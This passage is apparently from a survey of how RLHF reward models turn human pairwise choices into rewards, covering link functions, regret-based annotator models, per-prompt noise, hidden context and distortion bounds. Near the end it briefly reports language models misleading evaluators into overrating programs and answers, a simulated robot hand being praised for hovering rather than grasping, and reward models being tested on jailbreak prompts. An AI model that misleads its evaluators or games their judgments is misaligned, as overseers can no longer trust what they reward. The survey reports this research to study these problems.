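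Shapira and colleagues prove that the log-odds give the right direction if the Bradley-Terry model's errors are small enough, but the errors must be very small when choices are nearly certain. With choice rates as high as 98%, an average log-odds of 0.316 is guaranteed to give the right direction only if the model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than about 0.6 percentage points on average.

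### Learning the link along with the policy

If we can't tell which link is right, we could try to estimate it. Economists have done this for choices between two options since the 1980s, and *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) adapts their methods to language models.

The approach uses the same relation between rewards and policies as DPO. For the best policy π, the reward gap between two answers is β × t, where

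t = ln( π(A) / π₀(A) ) − ln( π(B) / π₀(B) )

The probability of choosing A therefore depends on t alone:

P(A chosen over B) = G(t)

Economists call this a single-index model because the prompt and the two answers affect the choice only through one number, the index t. DPO assumes that G is logistic, while Kallus assumes only that G rises with t and lets G absorb the unknown β and noise scale. This leaves the rewards without a unit, which does no harm here because Kallus fixes in advance how far the policy may move from the starting model, so doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

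With only two possible answers to each prompt, we can't rule out that a wrong link function has stretched some reward gaps more than others, which would change the policy. Gaps of 1 and 2 under one link function can produce the same choices as gaps of 1 and 4 under another. A third answer helps because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If those two smaller gaps are each 1, the gap between A and C is 2. Squaring the gaps gives 1, 1 and 4, which no three rewards could produce. If the possible answers are varied enough to supply gaps of every size, multiplying by a constant is the only stretch that always preserves these sums.

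Annotators don't have to judge all three pairs for the same prompt, but the data collection must be able to produce any of them. With one comparison per prompt, the policy has to learn from similar prompts how the gaps relate to each other, as a Bradley-Terry reward model does.

Kallus develops three ways to train the policy:

- **Profiled (PSPO):** For each candidate policy, find the increasing curve that best fits the choices, then select the policy whose curve fits best. Kallus proves that this approaches the best policy as the data grow, but not how quickly, and small changes in the policy can make the fit jump around.
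- **Orthogonalized (OSPO):** For each candidate policy, estimate a smooth curve from the choices made at nearby values of t. Small errors in this curve have little effect on the policy, and Kallus can prove how quickly the policy improves with more data. The method can't distinguish an index from its negative, so a final check has to make sure that higher values go with winning.
- **Ranking (RSPO):** Compare pairs with other pairs. The index should be higher in a comparison that the first answer won than in one that it lost. This needs no estimate of the curve, but the exact ranking objective is hard to optimise, so the practical version uses a logistic curve as a substitute.

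Kallus first tested these methods in a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, repeated 1,000 times. The simulated judges' choices initially followed a logistic curve, and Kallus then flattened the middle of that curve. With the flattest curve, judges chose the better option 56% of the time when the gap between options was 1, and 94% of the time when it was 2. Under a Bradley-Terry model, these rates would imply that the second gap was more than 11 times the first.

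All the methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO got worse as the link curve flattened. The ranking method eventually got worse too, which Kallus attributes to its logistic substitute. The profiled method was weaker overall, but the change in link hardly affected it. The orthogonalized method did best throughout.

In a second experiment, Kallus trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 5,000 prompts. An existing reward model supplied the true rewards, and simulated judges chose between answers using the same family of curves as before. DPO again did worse as the link became less logistic, while the new methods held up better. But this time the profiled and orthogonalized methods were unstable, and the ranking method was the most reliable of the three. Four repetitions are too few to tell which is best. The results show that a wrong link can harm a policy, but they don't show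 how wrong the logistic link is for human annotators, because no people took part in either experiment.

The methods also keep several assumptions of the Bradley-Terry approach. Each answer still has one reward, and the language model must be able to represent the best policy. Most importantly, the same curve must apply to every pair. Kallus notes that if the noise can differ from pair to pair in unknown ways, the choices generally show only which answer is better, unless the index has a very simple form.

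### Using only the direction of improvement

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating the link by using only which of two policies a judge prefers. Their method makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and has both versions attempt the task. A judge then says which version did better, and several such judgments can decide by majority vote. The method moves the parameters in the direction of the change if the changed version wins, and in the opposite direction if it loses. The size of the improvement doesn't matter, so the method doesn't need to convert choice rates into gaps. But it needs new judgments at every step, so developers can't use it with an existing dataset.

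Zhang and Ying tested it on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with simulated judges whose choices followed either a logistic or a linear link. The closest competitor, ZPG, makes the same kind of random changes but uses the logistic link to estimate how much better one version is. Evolution strategies keep whichever version the judge prefers. The last two methods are a form of DPO that collects new choices during training and a reward model combined with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives average final scores over 50 runs.

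| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategies | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the judges switched from the logistic to the linear link, ZPG lost 22% of its score on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost 3% and 2%. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's larger drops to the mismatch between the assumed and actual links, but it may not explain all of them. Evolution strategies assume no link, yet they also lost 22% on Hopper and gained a third on HalfCheetah, so the change of judge must have had other effects. Each method also received only one comparison per update, and a single win or loss gave ZPG little basis for estimating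 the size of an improvement under either link.

Sign-SZPO still assumes that judges respond only to the reward gap and choose the better side more than half the time. Even then, the version that wins more often isn't always the one with the higher average reward. Suppose the cautious style of goldfish poem always earns a reward of 2, while the bold style earns 4 in 40% of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 2.2. Judges with a logistic link and a noise scale of 0.2 would choose the bold poem about 40% of the time, so a majority vote would favour the cautious style. With a noise scale of 1, they would choose the bold poem 51% of the time, and the majority would favour the bold style. With single comparisons, the direction of training can therefore still depend on the link.

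Zhang and Ying deal with this in their proof by having the judge compare large batches, so that each batch's average reward is close to that of the version that produced it. An annotator would have to read a hundred cautious poems and a hundred bold ones and decide which set was better on average, without giving the occasional excellent poem too much or too little weight. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to do this accurately.

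## What annotators are assumed to compare

Developers have to choose a link function and also assume what annotators are comparing. When annotators compare two finished poems, developers assume they are judging the value of each whole text. The right assumption is less clear when annotators watch two short clips of a robot or a game character partway through a task. They might choose the clip in which the agent earns more reward, or the one in which it acts more sensibly. If developers assume the wrong basis for comparison, they can learn the wrong rewards even with the correct link function.

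### Partial return and regret

Most work on clips assumes that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards inside each clip. The main alternative is regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If nothing in the task depends on chance,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given position if it made no mistakes.

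In a hypothetical task, a delivery van is on a single row of squares, five moves from its destination. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and ends the task. A coin two squares behind the van gives a reward of 1 every time the van drives onto it. In one clip the van drives back two squares to the coin, and in the other it drives two squares towards the destination.

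| | Back to the coin | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Best possible reward afterwards | 43 | 47 |
| Best possible total | 42 | 45 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

From its starting square the van can earn at most 45, so driving back to the coin wastes 3. With a logistic link and s set to 1, annotators who compare partial returns would choose the coin clip 73% of the time, while those who compare regrets would choose the other clip 95% of the time.

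When outcomes depend on chance, regret uses expected rewards, so it measures the quality of the decision rather than its outcome. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return but also some regret, because the ticket was expected to lose money.

### Which one fits people's choices

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested both quantities with a larger version of this game. A van on a 10 × 10 grid earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move reduced its total, and it could also pass coins and roadblocks. Online workers learned the rewards as dollar amounts, played practice rounds, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. Because the experimenters set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip. After removing participants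 who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

Each model's score was its cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. In ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on choices left out of the fitting, the loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Each model had its own fitted noise scale, so the difference doesn't come from assuming the wrong amount of randomness.

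Regret fits better than partial return, but neither model fits very well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means that it typically gives the recorded choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Part of the remaining loss comes from people who answered "same", since any model has a loss of at least 0.69 on a tie.

The instructions may have slightly favoured the regret model, because they stated that the goal was to maximise the van's financial outcome, which would draw attention to where the van was heading. But Knox and colleagues had also made the best route hard to spot, which would work against the regret model because it assumes that people can recognise that route.

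They then learned rewards from the choices and worked out the best policy for each set of rewards. With roughly 20 to 90 training choices, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both always led to one, though the regret policies usually scored higher.

Even this comparison favored partial return, because the experimenters had collected extra pairs solely to help it. Without those pairs, it led to policies that did worse than moving at random. The problem was that choices between clips with the same number of moves can't reveal a constant added to every move's reward, so they don't fix the zero of the reward scale. Suppose the learned rewards in the one-row example are all 0.6 too high. Driving onto the coin and off again has a true reward of −1 but a learned reward of 0.2, so the van shuttles back and forth forever and never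 makes its delivery.

In the extra pairs, one clip ended the task early and the other didn't, so the choices contained some information about the constant. The regret model doesn't need such pairs, because a constant that changes the best behaviour also changes which clips fall short of it.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people compare regrets, it is odd that models based on partial return have worked as well as they have. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by much of the same team, offers an explanation.

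The advantage of a move is the expected total reward after making it, minus the expected total reward after the best move available. It is 0 for the best move and negative for any other. A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its moves' advantages. So if annotators compare regrets but developers fit the partial return model, the "reward" the developers learn for each move is an estimate of its advantage.

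In the one-row example, every move towards the destination would get 0. The first move back would get −2, and the second, onto the coin, would get −1. A policy that maximises the sum of these numbers still drives straight to the destination, because any detour makes the sum negative. Knox and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as rewards always preserves the best policies. Training can also be faster with advantages than with the true rewards, because each move's advantage already reflects its later consequences.

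Estimated advantages are less safe to use as rewards, because the estimate for the best move in a position may be above or below 0. The policy will avoid finishing the task if some loop of moves has a positive total, and will head for an ending if every loop has a negative total, even in tasks where it should carry on. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared using the estimates as rewards with making the move that had the highest estimate. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total of the best loop correctly predicted which method did better.

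### Training annotators to fit the formula

Developers could try to get people to choose by the formula a reward model assumes, instead of looking for a formula that fits how people already choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They showed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, taught people to calculate one of the two and choose by it, or only reworded the question. They also tested whether the teaching carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. The table gives the share of choices that each rule predicted correctly, first for people who had no intervention and then for those who did.

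| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching the rule, then changing the game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without any intervention, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did in all four experiments. Displaying the numbers had a large effect, but developers couldn't do this in practice because it requires the rewards they are trying to learn. Teaching people either rule worked in the original game, but only teaching partial return also worked in the new one. People taught regret found it harder to stay focused through that study, possibly because the calculation tired them.

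The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards partial return, but asking which "reflects better decision-making" had no clear effect. The groups were small, with ten people in each teaching group and nine in each rewording group.

Most of the interventions also improved the learned rewards. The exception was teaching partial return in the original game, where people followed the rule but the learned rewards often led to poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a lack of pairs in which one clip ends early, without which choices that follow partial return can't determine the rewards. Adding 50 artificial choices on such pairs helped.

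Teaching annotators to choose the way the formula assumes is also somewhat backwards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their underlying rewards into choices, not the rewards themselves. This is plausible in the game, because everyone had learned the same dollar values. But when asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people taught partial return gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, against 6.3 for people taught regret. Annotators taught partial return therefore probably made some choices that they thought were wrong.

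Nobody knows the true rewards for poems, so developers couldn't tell whether training had changed what annotators value or only how they report it. A better fit afterwards would show that the training had worked, but not that the formula described anyone's preferences. Without training, though, each annotator has to choose a rule, and the developers don't know which rule each one chose.

### What annotators believe about the agent

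The regret model assumes that annotators judge a clip as if the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) instead assume that annotators judge a clip by its "bootstrapped return", the rewards in the clip plus the rewards they expect afterwards, even if those expectations are wrong. This makes it possible to separate annotators' goals from their mistaken beliefs. For example, someone may reject a clip of a van taking a shortcut because they wrongly think the road ahead is closed, rather than because they dislike shortcuts.

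Annotators' preferences also depend on how skilled they expect the agent to be. In an example from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An annotator who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car follows that preference but steers imperfectly, it may drive off the cliff.

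Dandekar and colleagues simulated how annotators' beliefs about an agent affect the policy it learns, using a small grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, policies trained with annotators who knew this scored −7.36 on average, while those trained with annotators who expected no random moves scored −8.45. When the agent never moved at random, accurate beliefs led to an average score of 7.92, and expecting random moves half the time led to 3.47. But accurate beliefs didn't always lead to higher scores. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, expecting no random moves led to 3.11, compared with 1.47 for accurate beliefs.

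To test whether such beliefs affect real people, they showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. Each group had 46 people. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen the good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015), and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

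A crash video might also make people wary of fast driving in general. People who had seen it wrote more critically about this car's skills, which supports the explanation that the video changed their beliefs about the car but doesn't rule out general wariness. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators typical examples of the current model's behavior, and warn that hand-picked examples would manipulate their choices.

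Annotators can also be wrong about what happened in the clip itself. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes praised the hand when it was only in front of the ball. Developers who knew that the evaluators believed they had seen a grasp could credit the praise to grasping instead of hovering.

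Lang and Forré work out when this kind of correction can recover what people value. The things people believe they see must vary enough to be told apart. If evaluators always believed that a touch and a grasp occurred together, for example, no one could tell from their praise which of the two they liked. The method also requires a usable model of people's beliefs, and Lang and Forré offer only a preliminary proposal for building one from an AI model's internal representations.

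### Alternatives the annotator never considered

A choice is informative only if we know what the person could have chosen instead. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

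Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors with a robot that learned from demonstrated routes. Most of the errors did no harm, because the robot's best route stayed the same. But in one realistic case, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and had to demonstrate a long route that crossed lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal, and it learned badly wrong rewards.

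In the worst cases, a robot can learn the opposite of what the shopper prefers. Suppose the shopper takes the better of two bad packets, and the robot compares that packet only with good ones the shopper never saw. The robot will conclude that the shopper likes whatever makes the packet bad.

Pairwise comparisons largely avoid this problem because the alternatives are the two items on the screen, but other kinds of feedback don't. A thumbs up for a poem doesn't show what the reader was comparing it with, and an annotator who writes an ideal answer can choose only among the answers they can think of.

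### How much of this applies to written answers

None of these experiments asked people to judge written answers. When people compare two complete answers to the same prompt and nothing follows, partial return and regret lead to the same choices. V(start) is the same for both answers and V(end) is 0, so the answer with the higher reward has the lower regret by the same amount. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models takes this single-step form.

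The difference between comparing immediate value and comparing regret reappears when a conversation continues. Suppose a user asks for a goldfish poem. One reply supplies a poem worth 2, which a later revision could raise to 3. Another asks who the poem is for, which is worth nothing yet but makes a poem worth 4 possible. An annotator who compares immediate value will choose the first reply, while one who compares regret will choose the question because it can lead to the better poem. But if the second annotator doubts the model's skill and expects a poem worth only 2 after the question, they will also choose the first reply. Someone judging part of a coding agent's work has to make similar guesses about how well the agent will do the rest.

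Developers commonly train chat models to maximise the score of each reply separately, as if later turns didn't matter. Knox and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that this makes sense if annotators compare regrets, because the score then includes the later consequences. If annotators compare only immediate value, the same training code ignores those consequences.

Summing the scores over a whole conversation would be riskier. Because the scores' zero point is arbitrary, the total could reward a policy for prolonging a conversation or for cutting it short. Also, if annotators compare only the immediate value of single replies, their choices can't show how much a later turn should count relative to the current one.

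Annotators can be mistaken about what even a single reply contains. Lang and Forré cite research in which language models misled people who lacked time or expertise into overrating computer programs and answers to questions. If an annotator prefers a fluent medical answer because they missed a wrong dose in it, the fitted reward goes up for the answer with the wrong dose, not for the answer they think they read.

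## Noise that differs between questions and between people

Even if annotators compare what developers think they compare and the link function is logistic, the Bradley-Terry model still requires every comparison to be equally noisy, which seems unlikely. People probably choose more consistently between two poems about goldfish than between two long answers about drug interactions, and a pharmacist would probably judge the drug answers more consistently than a layperson would.

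If the noise scale depends on the prompt, the choice probability becomes

P(A chosen over B) = F( (r(A) − r(B)) / s(prompt) )

As before, doubling every reward together with s leaves the choices unchanged. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that the same is true if we double the rewards and s for only one prompt. Suppose the better of two poems is ahead by 1 and s is 1, while the better of two medical answers is ahead by 10 and s is 10. Annotators choose the better text 73% of the time in both cases, so we can't tell from their choices whether a question is hard and matters a lot or is easy and matters little. A reward model with s fixed at 1 gives both pairs a reward gap of 1.

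This mistake changes what the policy learns, even though it leaves the order of the answers to both prompts the same. If the two medical answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the best policy for the true gap gives the better answer more than 99.99% of the time, compared with 73% for the fitted gap. Dividing a prompt's rewards by s has the same effect on the best policy as making the KL penalty s times as strong for that prompt, so the policy improves least on the questions that annotators found hardest.

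### Estimating the noise for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues try to correct for this in a version of DPO that learns a scale q for each prompt. Their extra data are the grades in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. They turn each grade into a margin, with equal steps between grades, and train the policy to raise

(reward gap − margin) / q

for every pair. They also work out when known margins would determine q. Suppose we knew this score for three comparisons, A over B, B over C and A over C, and every margin was 1. If we add the first two scores and subtract the third, the reward gaps cancel and leave −1/q, which gives us the scale. If the margins were 1, 1 and 2, they would cancel too, and we would learn nothing about q. So the margins help only if they don't add up like distances along a line, and grades that formed a perfect interval scale would be useless for this purpose. The reason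 is that the method treats a margin as a hurdle for the reward gap to clear. If the margin measured the gap itself, a single pair with a known choice rate would be enough.

Real data lack known scores, and most prompts in the training data have only one pair of answers. Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate q from similarities between prompts. They train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and record how far each held-out pair's gap is above or below its margin. A small network then learns to predict q from features of the prompt. They keep q between 0.5 and 2, so the method can correct at most a fourfold difference in noise between prompts, well below the tenfold difference in the medical example.

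The network may respond to things other than noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a prompt whose answers vary more in length can get a larger q even if nothing else about it differs. Their best version divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens (the word pieces the model processes) to correct for length. The table shows how often policies beat an ordinary DPO policy on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, as judged by another reward model.

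| | q fixed at 1 | Learned q |
|---|---|---|
| 1-billion-parameter model, no length correction | 50.6% | 55.9% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, no length correction | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, length correction | 56.6% | 65.3% |

For the larger model, the learned scale made little difference until Khorasani and colleagues also corrected for length. The results come from one training run per method, and the judge was a reward model that may have its own scale problems. On AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-corrected policy with a learned scale won 21.6% of comparisons against a stronger model's answers, the one with a fixed scale won 17.8%, and DPO won 16.4%. So the method seems useful, but they don't claim that q recovers the annotators' noise, since q could also reflect unclear tasks or mistakes by the auxiliary policies.

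### What DPO's coefficient controls

The same ambiguity affects a setting that every developer who uses DPO has to choose. DPO has one coefficient, which developers usually think of as the KL penalty β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, restores the noise scale to the formula. The reward gap in DPO is β × t, where t is again how much further the policy has shifted towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one, so

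P(chosen answer wins) = F( (β / s) × t )

The coefficient is β/s, where β is the penalty and s is the noise scale. A value of 0.1 could mean a penalty of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1, or a penalty of 1 with a noise scale of 10. According to Kruzhilov, the choices alone can't separate the two, so someone has to fix the unit of reward by convention.

The coefficient, c, also affects how fast the policy learns. At the start of training, each pair pushes t upwards with a force of c/2. A small c should let the policy move far from its starting point, because the penalty is weak relative to the noise, but it also makes every training step small. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3 with plain gradient descent and found that the policy barely moved when c was very small. The KL divergence reached 0.83 per token when c was 0.002 and 0.54 when c was 0.01.

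To fix this, Kruzhilov divides DPO's loss by c, which leaves the best policy the same but stops c from shrinking the steps. The change makes training easier to monitor, though it doesn't produce better policies than a well-tuned learning rate would, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it does. The standard loss depends only on c × t, so two runs can have almost the same loss while their policies differ greatly. In one such pair, the KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and the AlpacaEval win rates by about 14 percentage points.

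The results of Khorasani and colleagues are similarly ambiguous because dividing by q also changes how strongly each prompt affects training. A prompt with a q of 2 initially pushes the policy at most half as hard as one with a q of 1. Some of the improvement could therefore come from giving certain prompts less weight, whether or not q corrects their reward gaps.

### Estimating the noise for each annotator

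Noise can also differ between annotators. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) let 1/s depend on an annotator's age, education, familiarity with language models and other characteristics. They can estimate these effects because they assume that all annotators share one reward function. Under that assumption, a group that chooses A over B 73% of the time must be twice as noisy as one that does so 88% of the time, like the hurried and careful annotators earlier. The data determine only the ratio between noise levels, so Liu and colleagues set the unit by fixing the contribution of one characteristic in advance.

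The model was fitted to PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, after the ratings were converted into 42,306 pairwise choices. People aged 55 to 64 appeared more consistent than the baseline group, as did people who were somewhat familiar with language models. People who weren't sure whether they had used one directly appeared slightly less consistent. Fluent English had a very small positive effect on consistency.

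Liu and colleagues call this quality "rationality", but the estimates depend heavily on the assumption of a shared reward. If the group that chose A 73% of the time simply cared half as much about the difference, its choices would look the same. Someone with firm but unusual tastes would also look noisy, because noise is the model's only explanation for disagreement with the shared reward. The model even allows 1/s to be negative, for people who tend to choose the answer with the lower reward.

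The experiments don't show whether modelling annotators' noise gives better rewards. Liu and colleagues generated up to 128 answers to each prompt and selected the one with either the highest estimated reward or, more cautiously, the highest lower end of the reward's confidence interval. In 17 of 20 comparisons, another reward model scored the cautious method's answers higher, usually by a small amount. But both methods used the same fitted rewards, so the comparison tests only the benefit of cautious selection.

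In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) drop the assumption that everyone shares a reward. They group judgments by the reasons people gave, a list of human values, or demographics, and give each group its own rewards and noise scale. This can improve predictions of what each group will choose. But we could double both a group's rewards and its noise scale without changing any prediction, so a large fitted scale doesn't show that the group is careless.

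### When people want different things

Pooling the choices of people with different utilities can reverse the order of two answers, even if everyone has the same noise scale. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer poem A by 2 units, 40% prefer poem B by 5 units, and s is 1 for everyone. On average, B is better by

0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8

Those who prefer A choose it 88.1% of the time, and those who prefer B choose A 0.7% of the time. Overall, annotators choose A

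0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 0.7% = 53.1%

of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices puts A ahead by 0.12.

The logistic curve causes the reversal because it flattens out. A person who prefers B by 5 units already chooses it almost every time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices. Even if the 40% preferred B by 50 units, annotators would still choose A 52.8% of the time. More noise would remove the reversal here. With a noise scale of 2 for everyone, both preferences would fall on a steeper part of the curve, and annotators would choose A only 47% of the time.

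*The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the same effect more generally, when rewards are weighted sums of an answer's features and the data are normally distributed. In that case, RLHF recovers a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose the first answer. The variance is largest for people who are nearly indifferent and almost zero for people who are nearly certain. In the poem example, it is 0.105 for those who prefer A and 0.007 for those who prefer B.

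### Hidden context and Borda counting

A reward model's inputs include the prompt and the answers, but not who judged them or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they were using or a passing mood. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users and badly hurts the few who need it.

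Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others. The Borda count is also a voting rule in which candidates earn points for their position in each voter's ranking.

Borda counting can produce a different winner from a majority vote. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to each of the others, but the Borda counts are 55% for A, 72.5% for B and 22.5% for C, so B gets the highest reward. B could be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but it can also have a much lower average utility than A. If the first group values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the second values them at 0, 2 and 1, the average utilities are 5.5, 1.45 and 0.45. In every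 pair, most people prefer the answer with the higher average utility, yet the reward model still ranks B first.

People can also manipulate the result. If everyone in the first group pretended to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 55% for A, 45% for B and 50% for C, and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order matches average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer, which is close to Thurstone's simplest model. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. In the three-answer example, replacing the 10 with 1.1 would change no one's ranking but would give B the highest average.

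Developers can try to detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to give each answer a mean and a variance instead of one number. The formula resembles Thurstone's full law without the correlation, so the noise can differ from answer to answer. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The means accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in utility when they trained on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% when they combined the data without labeling which was which.

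They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. A second version of their model, which estimates the whole shape of each answer's distribution, did so in 32.1% of cases when they used the distribution's average and in 13.4% when they used a pessimistic score from its low end. The improvement therefore came from avoiding answers that people judged very differently. Avoiding such answers makes sense for jailbreaks, but it could also lower the scores of answers with information about the Pell Grant.

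### How much average utility pooled choices can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the result can get. They give every answer a utility between 0 and 1 for each person and assume that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same noise scale. They write β for its inverse, 1/s. Distortion is

average utility of the best policy / average utility of the learned policy

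in the worst possible population, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the learned policy may provide only half the utility that people could have had.

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (1 / (2s)) × (1 + e^(−1/s)) / (1 − e^(−1/s))

when there are many possible answers. The proof uses a population whose choices contain no information at all. For example, take a noise scale of about 0.22, at which a person chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of cases. Suppose 18.7% of people value A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A then wins exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other answer. No method can do better than guess which answer is A, although A has an average utility of 0.187 and the others have 0.081. The ratio is 2.3, just below the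 bound of 2.34.

RLHF can do worse than this bound. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at most D², and it is at least about 1/s, or twice D, when s is small. Nash learning from human feedback achieves D exactly. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. The table shows the two guarantees.

| Noise scale s | Best answer beats worst | Nash learning, and the limit for any method (D) | RLHF without a KL constraint, at most (D²) |
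|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 0.22 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

D measures how much the logistic curve bends between a utility gap of 0 and a gap of 1. Over this range, the curve lies below its tangent at 0 and above the straight line that joins its two ends, and D is the ratio of the slopes of these two lines. When s is large, the curve is almost straight over this range, so choice rates are nearly proportional to utility gaps and little utility is lost. The proof for Nash learning uses these lines once, because the learned policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy. The proof for RLHF uses them twice, because the reward model compares both answers with the other answers in the dataset and not with each other.

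A KL constraint can make RLHF much worse. Suppose the noise scale is 0.1 and there are three answers. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but two people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Almost everyone chooses C over A and over B, though the two unusual people make B beat C slightly more often than A beats C. If the dataset compares A and B with C 30,000 times as often as with each other, B gets a higher reward than A. If the starting model also almost never writes C, and the KL constraint keeps it that way, the policy learns to write B rather than A, although A has about 500 times the average utility.

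This example is extreme because it depends on tiny differences in choice rates and a very lopsided dataset. But Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with 1/s in such cases, and that it has no limit if the dataset can pair answers in any pattern. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee in all these cases. The paper leaves open how badly RLHF can do when the answers in the dataset come from the starting model itself, a condition that would rule out this example.

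Despite its good worst-case guarantee, Nash learning can choose the option with lower average utility for some populations. With the two poems, it would also choose A, because A wins 53% of the time. If we count each person's less preferred poem as 0, A has an average utility of 1.2 and B has 2, so Nash learning obtains only 60% of the available utility.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reduces the loss by letting the policy respond differently to different groups of users. The method satisfies the bound D for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. If everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the KL constraint allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

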